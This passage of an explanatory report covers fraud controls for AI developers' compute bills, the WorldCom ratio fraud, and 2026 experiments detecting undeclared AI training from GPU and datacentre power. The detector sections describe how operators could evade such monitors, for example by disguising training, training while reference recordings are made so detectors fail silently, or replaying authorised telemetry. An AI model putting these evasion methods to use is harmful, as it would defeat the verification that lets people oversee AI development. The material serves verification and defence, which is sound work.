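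According to Debevoise's *SEC Investigation Report* (2018), the companies already had procedures for verifying changes to suppliers' details, and strengthened them afterwards. Downes and colleagues add that the frauds often worked because employees did not understand the procedures or did not follow them. A payment system that blocks payments to any new account until a second person has confirmed it is a stronger control than a rule that relies on a busy clerk to remember a phone call. The second person has to use contact details that the developer already held, since a number in the email may belong to the thief.

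The Latvian company used the real supplier's name, so matching names would not have been enough to catch the fraud. Its address might have raised questions. LSM, Latvia's public broadcaster, reported that company records linked Quanta Computer Inc. SIA to an apartment building in Daugavpils. A large manufacturer may well have foreign subsidiaries, but it would be odd for one based in an apartment building to collect tens of millions of dollars.

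A developer can also ask each large supplier for a monthly list of unpaid invoices and compare it with its own ledger. If the ledger shows an invoice as paid but the supplier lists it as unpaid, the two records differ by the full amount. This can reveal a missing payment before the supplier complains. If a thief were diverting $8 million a month, the developer might lose one or two months' payments before it found out. The request must go to a trusted contact, because an impostor would send a list that matches the ledger.

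### A receiving report for computing time

Rented computing time comes without a delivery note, so the second document in the match is missing. Organisations often rely on somebody's word instead. The minimum standard for services in the US Department of Commerce's *Standard Accounts Payable Business Rules*, for instance, does not require a recorded receipt. The office that runs the programme approves the invoice, and this approval counts as verification that the services were received. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a research manager approving an invoice because they remember using the cluster a lot that month.

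A 1995 proposal from the administrative office of the US House of Representatives offers a better model. The office wanted to pay for equipment maintenance without waiting for invoices. GAO's *Title 7* (1995) describes the plan, in which a computer-generated list of the machines each contractor serviced would act as the receiving report. Staff would periodically count the machines and compare them with the list. GAO considered the integrity of the list essential, but it assessed the design without testing the system.

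For rented accelerators, the equivalent list would show which chips were available to the developer and for how many hours. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators at $2.00 an hour. An average month has 730 hours, so the expected bill is

10,000 × 730 × $2.00 = $14.6 million.

The supplier bills $15.3 million. The difference is $0.7 million, or 4.8% of the expected figure, and it could have several innocent causes.

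| Possible explanation | What it would take to account for the difference | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A longer month | 31 days contain 744 hours, which explains only $280,000 | The billing dates |
| Overage (use beyond the contracted amount) | 350,000 extra accelerator-hours, such as 2,000 more chips for 175 hours | The developer's own request, and the scheduler's record of the extra chips |
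| A price change | About $2.10 an hour instead of $2.00 | A signed contract amendment |
| Withdrawal of an earlier credit | $700,000 credited by mistake in a previous month | The earlier invoice |

New credits normally increase the amount to explain, because they lower the expected bill. If the chips were out of service for 2% of the month and the contract entitles the developer to a refund for that time, the expected bill falls to about $14.3 million and the amount to explain rises to nearly $1 million.

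Suppose the supplier says the extra charge is for overage. It is now billing for 7.65 million accelerator-hours, but 10,000 accelerators can provide at most 7.3 million in 730 hours. If the explanation is true, the scheduler should show extra machines. The developer should compare the billed hours with the cluster's total capacity, including idle time, because it pays for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. Slurm's breakdown of a cluster's time lists the parts of that total.

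This comparison is worth making even when the bill is exactly as expected. If the supplier charges $14.6 million but provides only 9,500 accelerators, the bill still matches the budget. But the scheduler's capacity is 6,935,000 hours, 365,000 fewer than the developer is paying for, so the developer is overpaying by $730,000 a month.

The supplier's paperwork can't change the scheduler's record if the developer runs the scheduler. One of the developer's administrators could still add nonexistent machines to the record, perhaps for a share of the money. Running a test job on every listed accelerator would expose these entries, as long as all the jobs ran at the same time. Otherwise one real machine could run the jobs for several fake entries in turn.

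Power use provides another, rougher check. If each accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, then in an ordinary month 10,000 accelerators that are busy 85% of the time draw an average of 10.8 megawatts, and 9,500 that are busy 90% of the time draw 10.6. That difference is too small to detect confidently from an electricity bill. During the simultaneous test, however, every chip is busy, so the two clusters should draw 12 and 11.4 megawatts. A meter and a power estimate that are each accurate to about 1% would be enough to detect the shortfall.

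An impostor who only sends invoices can't falsify power readings, but a dishonest cloud provider could if it owns the building and reports the readings to its customers. The developer would then need figures from the electricity utility, which may also include other tenants' usage.

A recent prosecution suggests how somebody could defeat an on-site count of machines. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men accused of sending AI servers to China in breach of export controls (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that the men set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later reused some of them for a government inspection. Two people allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers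 onto the replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent, and nobody has accused them of false billing. Running a test job would expose such a replica, which an inspector who checks only labels would accept as a server.

### Recent cases at AI companies

A brief news search found no reported case from 2025 or 2026 of a false compute bill or a diverted payment at an AI developer. The closest case concerns allegedly fake revenue. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software to businesses, with fraud. According to News India Times' *Former Chief Executive Officer and Chief Financial Officer of Nasdaq-Listed Company Charged*, the indictment alleges that the company invented nearly all its customers, and that employees or their relatives often signed contracts while posing as the customers' executives. Covering Katy News' *Fulshear man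 among two charged in federal fraud case* reports the allegation that at least 90% of the company's $421 million revenue for 2023 was fake. An outside investment research firm had already made the accusation publicly in August 2024.

The lack of reported payment frauds is weak evidence that none have happened. When Roberts reviewed Google's and Facebook's public filings in 2017, neither company had disclosed its loss to investors. People close to the companies suggested that Google and Facebook had judged the fraud too small to require disclosure.

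## A cost ratio kept at its expected level: WorldCom

Unlike Evaldas Rimasauskas, who could not alter the accounts of Google or Facebook, managers at WorldCom, a US telephone and internet company, could alter the accounts of the company they targeted, which was their own. Between 1999 and 2002 they had staff make more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. Most of that total was used to keep one cost ratio steady, because investors and analysts watched it closely.

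The ratio compared line costs with revenue. Line costs are the fees WorldCom paid other networks to carry part of its traffic. For a call from Chicago to Paris, it might pay a local company in Chicago and a French one in Paris. These fees made up about half of its expenses.

The fullest account is *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by new directors whom WorldCom's board appointed to investigate after the fraud came to light. They could not interview the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, or the controller, David Myers, so they are less certain about who ordered each entry than about the entries themselves.

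### How managers held the ratio at 42%

By late 2000 the true ratio was rising. WorldCom had signed long leases for network capacity that its customers turned out not to need, and competitors' price cuts were forcing it to charge less.

At first, managers hid the rise with accruals, which are amounts a company sets aside for bills it expects to receive. If the bills turn out smaller than expected, the company may release the excess, which reduces that quarter's costs. WorldCom released accruals without showing that there was any excess. The only recorded support for one $239 million release was a sticky note with the amount on it. Such releases cut reported line costs by about $3.3 billion in 1999 and 2000. In its complaint against Myers, the SEC alleged that senior managers stopped because they thought further releases carried too great a risk of discovery.

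They then began to record some line costs as assets. A company can list long-lasting equipment as an asset and spread its cost over several years. But line costs are fees for using someone else's network, which are an ordinary running cost, and the SEC pointed out that accounting rules require a company to deduct them from income immediately. WorldCom removed some of these fees from the ratio by recording them as assets.

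On 17 April 2001, after the first quarter had ended, staff estimated the ratio at about 50%, and the head of US operations reported that his team had found no way to reach the target. Nine days later, WorldCom announced a ratio of 42%. It had recorded $544 million of line costs as assets and offset another $227 million with an accrual.

Reported line costs of $4.108 billion at a ratio of 42% imply revenue of about $9.78 billion. Adding back the $771 million gives true line costs of $4.879 billion, or 50% of revenue. If C is the true cost, R is revenue and k is the ratio that people expect, the amount to hide is

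C − kR = 4.879 − 0.42 × 9.78 ≈ $0.77 billion.

WorldCom did the auditor's calculation in reverse, working out the difference first and then making an entry to remove it. It did this again in each of the next four quarters, recording a total of $3.5 billion of line costs as assets. Sullivan later argued that the entries represented unused capacity, but Beresford and colleagues found that their only consistent result was a ratio of 42%. According to the SEC, the entries and some smaller adjustments overstated pre-tax income by about $3.1 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002.

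Managers adjusted revenue in the same way. Handwritten notes from 1999 and 2000 show actual figures subtracted from "needed" ones and list entries to make up the gap. But the investigators identified only $958 million of improper revenue, out of about $110 billion, so the ratio stayed at its expected level mostly because of the false costs.

The entries pushed line costs below budget, which was a problem because managers were saying line costs were too high and demanding cuts. In September 2001 the budget staff, on instructions, retroactively reduced the year's line-cost budget by $2.7 billion. After that, anyone who compared actual line costs with the budget was comparing two figures that had both been changed to fit.

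### What Arthur Andersen compared

WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, compared items in the accounts with their values in the previous quarter or the same quarter a year earlier. In 2001 it relied partly on software to find unusual changes. When it found none, it concluded that it did not need to look further.

Rules such as AS 2305 require an expected figure to have a plausible and predictable link to the amount being tested. In a collapsing market, last year's ratio had no such link to this year's. An auditor who started from WorldCom's leases and its competitors' prices would have expected the ratio to rise. If that auditor had expected 50%, the reported 42% would have been eight percentage points below expectation. Beresford and colleagues thought the steady ratio should itself have raised questions, given the state of the industry.

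The figures for the earlier quarters were also false, so a comparison of 2001 with 2000 used false figures for both years. Managers took their target from the first quarter of 2000, when the reported ratio was 41%, but WorldCom had released $493 million of accruals that quarter to reduce its reported line costs.

Andersen also made mistakes with the software, sometimes comparing one quarter's results for the whole company with another quarter's for only part of it. The investigators could not tell whether correct use would have revealed anything. They saw only some of Andersen's papers, and its staff refused to speak to them.

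Andersen had other ways to find the entries. It asked for lists of large adjustments made after each quarter closed, but its papers contain no such lists. WorldCom repeatedly refused it access to the computerised ledger, and Andersen did not complain to the board's audit committee. In June 2001 its team met to brainstorm how managers might falsify the accounts. They named improperly recording costs as assets, but judged it unlikely.

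Examining individual items might not have worked either, because WorldCom's managers saw Andersen's plan in advance. In August 2001 Andersen proposed to sample projects under construction, the category that held the first $544 million. Within days a WorldCom manager moved the money out of that category and divided nearly all of it into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each.

### Which other figures moved

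One reply is that a fraud like this should be detectable. Every bookkeeping entry has two sides, so removing a cost from one ratio must change some other figure.

WorldCom's $544 million entry reduced its line costs by 11% in the first quarter of 2001. It also raised capital spending, the money a company invests in long-lasting assets, by 32%, from $1.691 billion to $2.235 billion. Someone with a good forecast of capital spending would have had a better chance of noticing the entry than someone watching line costs.

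Reported capital spending also looked reasonable, because the board had asked for cuts and the reports it received showed spending going down. Actual spending was falling much faster, and the false entries made up part of the difference. Total assets were too large for the entries to stand out. WorldCom later wrote off about $80 billion of its assets, so $544 million was probably less than 1% of the total.

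People closer to the spending did see a discrepancy. The chief operating officer, whose staff did most of the spending, noticed in 2001 that the public spending figures were higher than his own. He asked Sullivan about it, did not understand the answer and did not pursue the matter. By spring 2002 WorldCom had told analysts that it would invest about $5 billion that year, while Sullivan was telling the people who ran the network to keep to $2.4 billion. Outsiders may have noticed too. Two WorldCom managers recalled that sales representatives from Nortel, an equipment maker, had asked why they were not getting their fair share of the company's spending.

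So the reply is correct, but it helps only if someone knows precisely what to expect of the figure that moves and is willing to investigate the difference. The entries also didn't change what WorldCom owed other networks, so comparing recorded line costs with those networks' bills, after allowing for late bills, would probably have exposed the entries.

### How the internal auditors traced the entries

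WorldCom's internal auditors nearly found the fraud in late 2001. During a review of capital spending, they received a chart that listed $2.3 billion under "Corporate" for the first nine months of the year, about a third of the company's total. The group responsible for the whole telecommunications network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, one of the auditors, asked what the corporate projects were. A revised chart soon left out most of the amount, and the auditors' final report explained the omission in a footnote that mentioned line costs. The chart was only background to their review, and they did not investigate further.

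In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit, brought a follow-up review forward. Her team compared several internal reports of capital spending and asked why they disagreed. A finance director attributed some of the gap to "prepaid capacity", which was running at about $800 million a quarter, but said he did not understand it. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the review, but the team carried on. Once another auditor, Gene Morse, gained access to the computerised journal, he quickly found an entry because it was a very large, round number.

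The team then looked for documents supporting it. On 17 June Cooper and Smith questioned an accountant who had made one of the entries, then her superior, and then Myers, who said he had no support for the entries and would not create any. WorldCom announced the false entries on 25 June.

The auditors reconciled two sets of records and asked for evidence of the items that did not match, which did not require a forecast of line costs. WorldCom normally issued an authorisation for each capital project, and the false assets had none. If an independent reviewer had matched new assets against authorisations every quarter, the first $544 million would have stood out, just as an account without a billing address stood out at Berkeley.

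Staff in the departments that kept these records noticed the entries during 2001, and some refused to make them. But they reported to the managers ordering the entries, and they knew that internal audit reported partly to Sullivan.

### When a ratio is evidence

A ratio is not evidence if the party being checked can set both of its terms, because that party can produce any ratio, whatever the true figures are. At WorldCom, control over reported line costs alone was nearly enough to do this. Even if an outsider had certified every dollar of revenue, managers could still have reported line costs equal to 42% of it.

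An independent term limits false reporting if the expected ratio is right. Suppose each shop in a chain sells about $1 million of goods a year and anyone can count the shops. If a company with 500 shops claims sales of $800 million, the ratio will look odd. To keep it normal, the company has to report about $500 million, which is the truth. At WorldCom the true ratio had risen to about 50%, so managers could hide eight cents of cost per dollar of revenue from anyone who still expected 42%. The checker therefore needs at least one term that the company cannot alter and an expected ratio that does not come from the company's own past reports.

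### Comparing revenue with physical measures

In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009) tested data such as counts of shops and warehouses. The companies in their sample were ones the SEC had charged with reporting false revenue in at least one annual report. Auditing students at three universities paired each company with a competitor that had not been charged and collected published measures of both firms' capacity. For each pair, the researchers compared revenue growth with growth in these measures, from the year before the fraud to its first year.

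Revenue growth was more often inconsistent with physical growth at the fraud firms than at their competitors. The gap still helped distinguish the two groups after the researchers accounted for other known signs of fraud. Brazel told the Journal of Accountancy that people who falsify accounts "don't cover their tracks with the nonfinancial measures". Ames, Brazel and colleagues later suggested that measures from independent sources, such as customer satisfaction surveys, are especially hard to falsify.

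The study is a limited guide to everyday checking. It includes only frauds that the SEC discovered, and a company that also falsified its physical measures might have escaped discovery. It concerns false revenue, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect false costs like WorldCom's. By design, half of its companies were fraudulent. Fraud is normally rare, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms in everyday use.

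Auditors may also overlook such a gap when it is in front of them. *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures* (Brazel, Jones and Prawitt, 2014) found that auditors did not give inconsistent measures more weight just because the risk of fraud was high. They reacted appropriately when prompted, and the prompt influenced them more when they had assessed the fraud risk as high. Andersen seems to have had the same difficulty, since it rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but did not make its tests more thorough.

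A later study by Jones, Brazel and Qiyang Lian, which Shipman summarised for North Carolina State University, is closer to WorldCom's situation. When revenue fell across an industry, some companies committed fraud to keep their reported revenue high. Such a company would look steady compared with the year before but odd compared with its competitors.

### Ratios for an AI developer

An AI developer has several such ratios besides useful output per accelerator-hour, which might have revealed ROME's mining. In the table, accelerator-hours are all those the developer has reserved, including idle ones.

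| Ratio | Innocent causes of change | Effect of diversion | Who controls the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost to revenue | Prices, demand, capacity bought early | False bills raise it; recording running costs as investment lowers it | Management for both, though suppliers can confirm bills |
| Cost per accelerator-hour | Newer chips, more short-term rental | Overbilling raises it; theft of chip time leaves it unchanged | Supplier for the price; cluster administrators for the hours |
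| Cost per million tokens served | Cheaper models, better software | Using serving chips for other work raises it | Finance staff for the cost; engineers for the token count |
| Energy per accelerator-hour | Newer chips, hot weather, busier chips | Secret work on idle chips raises it; nonexistent chips lower it | Utility for the energy; cluster administrators for the hours |
| Research compute to serving compute | A large training run, a surge in customers | Secret work raises it if labelled research and lowers it if labelled serving | The developer for both |

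The last ratio is the easiest to manipulate because it depends on how the developer labels its own work. Anthropic's 2026 filing for a share sale shows how little outsiders can check those labels. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all its work and does not explain how it divides the cost between research and customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. The ratio of research and internal spending to customer spending was at least about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 a year earlier.

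Suppose a dishonest developer with the same accounts relabelled $500 million of serving costs as research. The share of revenue left after serving costs would rise from 85% to 88%, which would please investors. Total compute cost would stay at 55% of revenue. The ratio of research to serving costs would jump from 2.5 to 3.4. But that ratio had just doubled for legitimate reasons, so few people could predict it precisely enough to object.

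The ratio of total compute cost to revenue is harder to disguise by relabelling, but it is not stable. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, so compute cost 48% of revenue. Compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter, based on revenue of $16.96 billion in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and compute spending of $9.9 billion in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A check that expected 48% again would have left about $1.7 billion unexplained. False invoices for $98 million, the sum Facebook reportedly lost, would have moved the ratio by only 0.6 percentage points.

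Anthropic's filing offers an innocent explanation. The company bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. An auditor could test this by reading the contracts and forecasting the cost of each kind separately. If a developer rents 80% of its accelerators at $2 an hour and 20% at $3, it should pay an average of $2.20. If the share rented at $3 doubles to 40%, the average should rise to $2.40. If the developer actually pays $2.50, ten cents an hour is unexplained, or $730,000 a month for 10,000 accelerators.

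In this industry, suppliers' confirmation of these prices is somewhat weaker as independent evidence than it would normally be, because some suppliers have other interests in the developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Such a supplier can affect both compute cost and revenue, so an auditor would also want evidence for each from another source.

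### How quickly old ratios expire

When prices fall, an expected cost ratio soon becomes far too high. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that Anthropic's compute cost fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Anyone still expecting 201% in the first half of 2026 would have accepted a compute bill of nearly $33 billion, when the actual bill was $8.95 billion.

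Ratios for individual models can go out of date even sooner. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure is the price to customers, but Anthropic also said that it had preserved its margins, so its own costs probably fell by a similar proportion. If a task that used to cost a developer $1.00 now costs 60 cents, somebody could divert 40 cents per task, and a check based on the old model's ratio would show no difference.

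A change in how the developer counts tokens can have the same effect. If a new model splits the same text into 30% more tokens and processing that text costs as much as before, the cost per million tokens falls by 23%. An engineer who knew this could use the apparent saving to hide other work on the same chips.

The developer would therefore need a new test on clean machines for each new model, as it would for a change to a training run. Someone outside the serving team should run the test.

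## Detecting undeclared training from electricity use: two 2026 experiments

A company that runs its own AI chips controls its computing records, much as WorldCom's managers controlled most of the records their auditors relied on. This matters for proposed international agreements that would restrict some large training runs but allow inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. An inspector, usually called the verifier, would have to check that a cluster declared for inference isn't secretly training a model.

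*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare how they use their large clusters, and that a verifier check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. The verifier can't rely on the company's own logs for this check, or on the readings built into today's GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator. Anyone with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress those readings (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*). But every calculation uses electricity, and a meter that the verifier owns and secures gives an independent record of that use.

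### Why total energy is not enough

The simplest check would compare the metered energy with the energy the declared work requires. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a check could miss. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, a declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. The verifier can't see those numbers, so the threshold has to allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation. If the operation uses only 1.10, that leaves 1.09 picojoules to spare. Hidden operations used as little as about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could provide cover for two hidden ones.

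Hidden work also needs time on the chip, which limits how much can be done. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, and hidden work equal to 116% of capacity would still be consistent with the energy total. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This estimate is pessimistic because the operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. But in real runs with matching energy totals, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

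They could reduce the worst case to 0.059, but only under several extra conditions. For example, the verifier must be able to rerun the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and assume that any hidden work is of a particular kind. There is no deployable way yet to read the clock speed independently. The two experiments below therefore used the pattern of electricity use over time instead of the total.

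### A detector that learns only permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared workloads were a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle chip. Other recordings contained ordinary training and training disguised in five general ways, such as alternating it with inference or running it beside inference on the same chip.

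The approach comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). A verifier with temporary access to the chips records what permitted work looks like, and later flags any activity that doesn't resemble it. This requires no examples of prohibited training, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

Kimpson cut the current into five-second windows and described each one with 25 measurements of its frequencies and rhythm, ignoring its overall strength. An isolation forest, here a set of 500 decision trees, then scored how unusual each window was. To build a tree, the software picks one of the measurements at random, splits the reference windows into two groups at a random value, and then keeps splitting the groups in the same way. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to separate from them,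 while an odd one is soon alone. If d is the average number of splits for a window and c is the average to expect in a random tree of that size, the standard score is

2^(−d/c).

A typical window therefore scores about 0.5, and a very unusual one scores close to 1.

Kimpson set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from a second set of permitted recordings. This set had 340 windows, so about 17 of them scored above the threshold. The threshold was 0.629, so the detector flags a window if separating it takes less than about two-thirds of the usual number of splits.

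For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window began every second. An alarm started when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows and ended after five consecutive unflagged windows, so one odd window alone could not start or end an alarm. This rule gives less protection than it seems to, because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, whether or not it was disguised. Kimpson also kept one day of recordings separate for testing, with 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, hidden among periods of inference. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as caught because the detector was mostly quiet between episodes. The detector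 still caught every episode with thresholds from the 90th to the 99th percentile, or with alarm rules from two-of-three to five-of-five.

On the same day, the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. Only 28.5 minutes were inference, and a detector that averaged six false alarms an hour could plausibly raise none in that time. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large cluster, because probes on each of 10,000 accelerators would together raise more than 1,100 an hour.

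The margin between permitted and prohibited work was also thin. In the hardest case, one of the runs that trained beside inference on the same chip, the lowest-scoring window scored 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. The threshold rose as high as 0.641 when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it. The run came from the data used to develop the detector, and the test day contained no hidden training of the same kind.

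An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. A verifier would still have to ask the operator what had been running, and the answer might be innocent.

### Incomplete and corrupt references

The verifier has to record permitted work on chips that the operator controls, so these reference recordings may be incomplete or the operator may corrupt them. Kimpson tested both possibilities and found that the effects depended on whether the problem was in the recordings used to build the forest or in those used to set the threshold.

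When the reference recording covered only text generation, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, even though idling and reading prompts were also permitted. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier can see that something is wrong.

The detector fails silently if the inspectors build the forest without idle time but include idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The forest then gives idle windows very high scores, and because these windows make up half of the threshold recordings, the 95th percentile falls among them. In Kimpson's test, the threshold rose to 0.786 and the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so a verifier who looked only at false alarms would have thought it slightly better than the working detector. Prompt reading was also missing from the forest, but the high threshold hid this omission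 by keeping prompt reading from setting off alarms.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier is making the recordings used to set the threshold. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, training needs to make up only about 5% of those recordings for the threshold to fall within the range of training scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training to the 340 permitted windows, the detector no longer flagged any part of the hardest run.

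Including training in the recordings used to build the forest has a different effect, making later training look normal. With 50 training windows among 730, the detector flagged no windows from a later run of full training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. It still flagged every window of a lighter kind of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The run that was hardest to hide went unflagged only with far more contamination, about 60% of the forest's recordings.

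A verifier can look for silent failures with a positive control, a known training run that a working detector should flag. The table shows which faults an ordinary training run would expose as a control.

| Fault in the reference | Alarms on permitted work | Hidden training | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in 8.8 hours | Caught | Detector flags 100% of windows |
| Only text generation recorded | Almost constant when idle | Hard to tell from false alarms | Not needed, because the failure is loud |
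| Idle time used for the threshold but not the forest | None | All 188 episodes missed | Detector flags 0.17%, which exposes the fault |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | No increase | Hardest run missed | Detector flags over 99%, so the fault stays hidden |
| Training makes up 7% of the forest's recordings | No increase | Full training missed | Full training exposes the fault; the lighter kind does not |

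In the fourth row, the control fails because ordinary training looks much less like permitted work than the hardest hidden run does. The threshold can rise high enough that the detector misses the hidden run but still flags the control. A useful control has to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the detector, even if building it doesn't require them.

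It would be better to prevent training during the recording. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, but did not test a way to do so. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier record permitted work on its own machines, which removes the operator's opportunity to interfere. However, those recordings must match the operator's chips, and they may not match well. Even on one GPU, a short reference taken from a single run flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Recording over several days makes the reference more representative, but the verifier then has to watch for longer.

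The reference stays fixed once it is complete, so an operator cannot shift it gradually the way a user could shift Cloudflare's rolling baseline. But any new kind of permitted work needs new recordings. Kimpson's declared work came from one model with 168 million parameters. A company that serves dozens of much larger models and often replaces them would have to keep updating the reference, and nobody has measured how much work that would take.

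### Detectors trained on labelled examples

The usual alternative is to give a detector labelled examples of both training and other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also measured the current of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

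They then made 680 recordings of training with four kinds of disguise. To measure how well the detector handled unfamiliar disguises, they tested it on each kind after training it on the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the kinds. For the fourth, a light form of training spread thinly through inference, detection fell to 48–88%. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in current when a model's parameters change raised detection to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed this rule for that particular disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle another unfamiliar one. Where they measured the effect on speed, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

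Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from the chips' own readings of power, temperature, memory use and other quantities. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and their detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mislabelled about 3% of windows without training as training. They also ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the detector on them. After each round, the detector recognised every disguise it had been trained on.

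In the last round, the evading side could study the previous round's detector, and its disguises succeeded up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some disguises of this type, the detector caught 43–87% of the training hidden by others it had not seen. Kimpson's experiment has no such direct test of adaptation, because nobody tuned its disguises against the detector. It also did not test the thinly spread training that had caused Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. Kimpson's 99.9% is therefore not directly comparable with these lower figures, and it might fall against an operator who could study the detector.

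Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on readings that the operator cannot change, which would require new security features in the hardware. Without those features, Gargiulo and Kulp note, an operator could replay readings from an authorised job while running a hidden one. An outside meter can also pick up activity that the GPU's own readings leave out. Rahman and Tajdari attached a smart plug to a desktop computer during 49 of their tests. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, so the equipment outside the GPU drew 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80.

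Kimpson compared the two approaches on the same recordings. The detector fitted only to permitted work and a detector trained on labelled data from the monitored GPU both caught all 188 episodes. In the 28.5 minutes of inference, the first raised no false alarms and the second raised three, but three are too few to show which detector is better.

Kimpson built two labelled detectors from another laboratory's data, the recordings published by Gargiulo and Kulp, and these did worse. The one trained with disguised examples caught the hardest run but flagged every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The one trained without them wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed the hardest run completely. Kimpson's versions were 91% accurate on the original recordings, compared with 97% for the original detectors, so this is not a fair ranking. The results do suggest that a labelled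 detector also needs good examples of the permitted work.

Labelled detectors have an advantage if an agreement restricts only training, because they can ignore other undeclared work. In Kimpson's test, the labelled detector trained on the monitored GPU raised no alarms on the non-AI work that set off the other detector continuously.

### The rhythm of training in a building's power

Operators may not let a verifier attach a probe to every GPU, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a meter on the electricity supply to a rack or a whole building could reveal training.

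Such a meter can detect large training runs because their chips all compute, pause to exchange results, and compute again in step, about once a second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing power swings, the power of an NVIDIA H100 falls by 80% within milliseconds when the exchange begins. A data centre's power use might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Inference normally has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

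Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the power readings. For training, they adapted a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle. Simulated power falls by only about 30% during the exchange, so the real rhythm may be easier to detect. They built their own model of inference and did not check it against measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false alarm rate will be higher than they reported.

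A real run's rhythm drifts, for the same reasons that the speed of Meta's training steps varied. A simple test that looks for a strong signal at a single frequency therefore works badly. It detected 98% of simulated runs with no drift, but only 23% when the rhythm typically strayed by 0.4 cycles per second.

The researchers instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the power at 23 frequencies, divides each by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm, which gives the signal's strength. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

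score = (total strength along the path − steps between frequencies) ÷ number of frames.

Suppose a rhythm has a strength of 2 in every frame, about 7.4 times the median power, and drifts by a total of ten steps. Its score is (36 × 2 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7, well above the threshold of roughly 0.91. Random noise also has strong points, but they are scattered, so a path that jumps between them incurs too large a penalty to score well. One simulated example of inference scored 0.73. The tracker is named after the Viterbi algorithm, which it uses to find the best path without trying every one.

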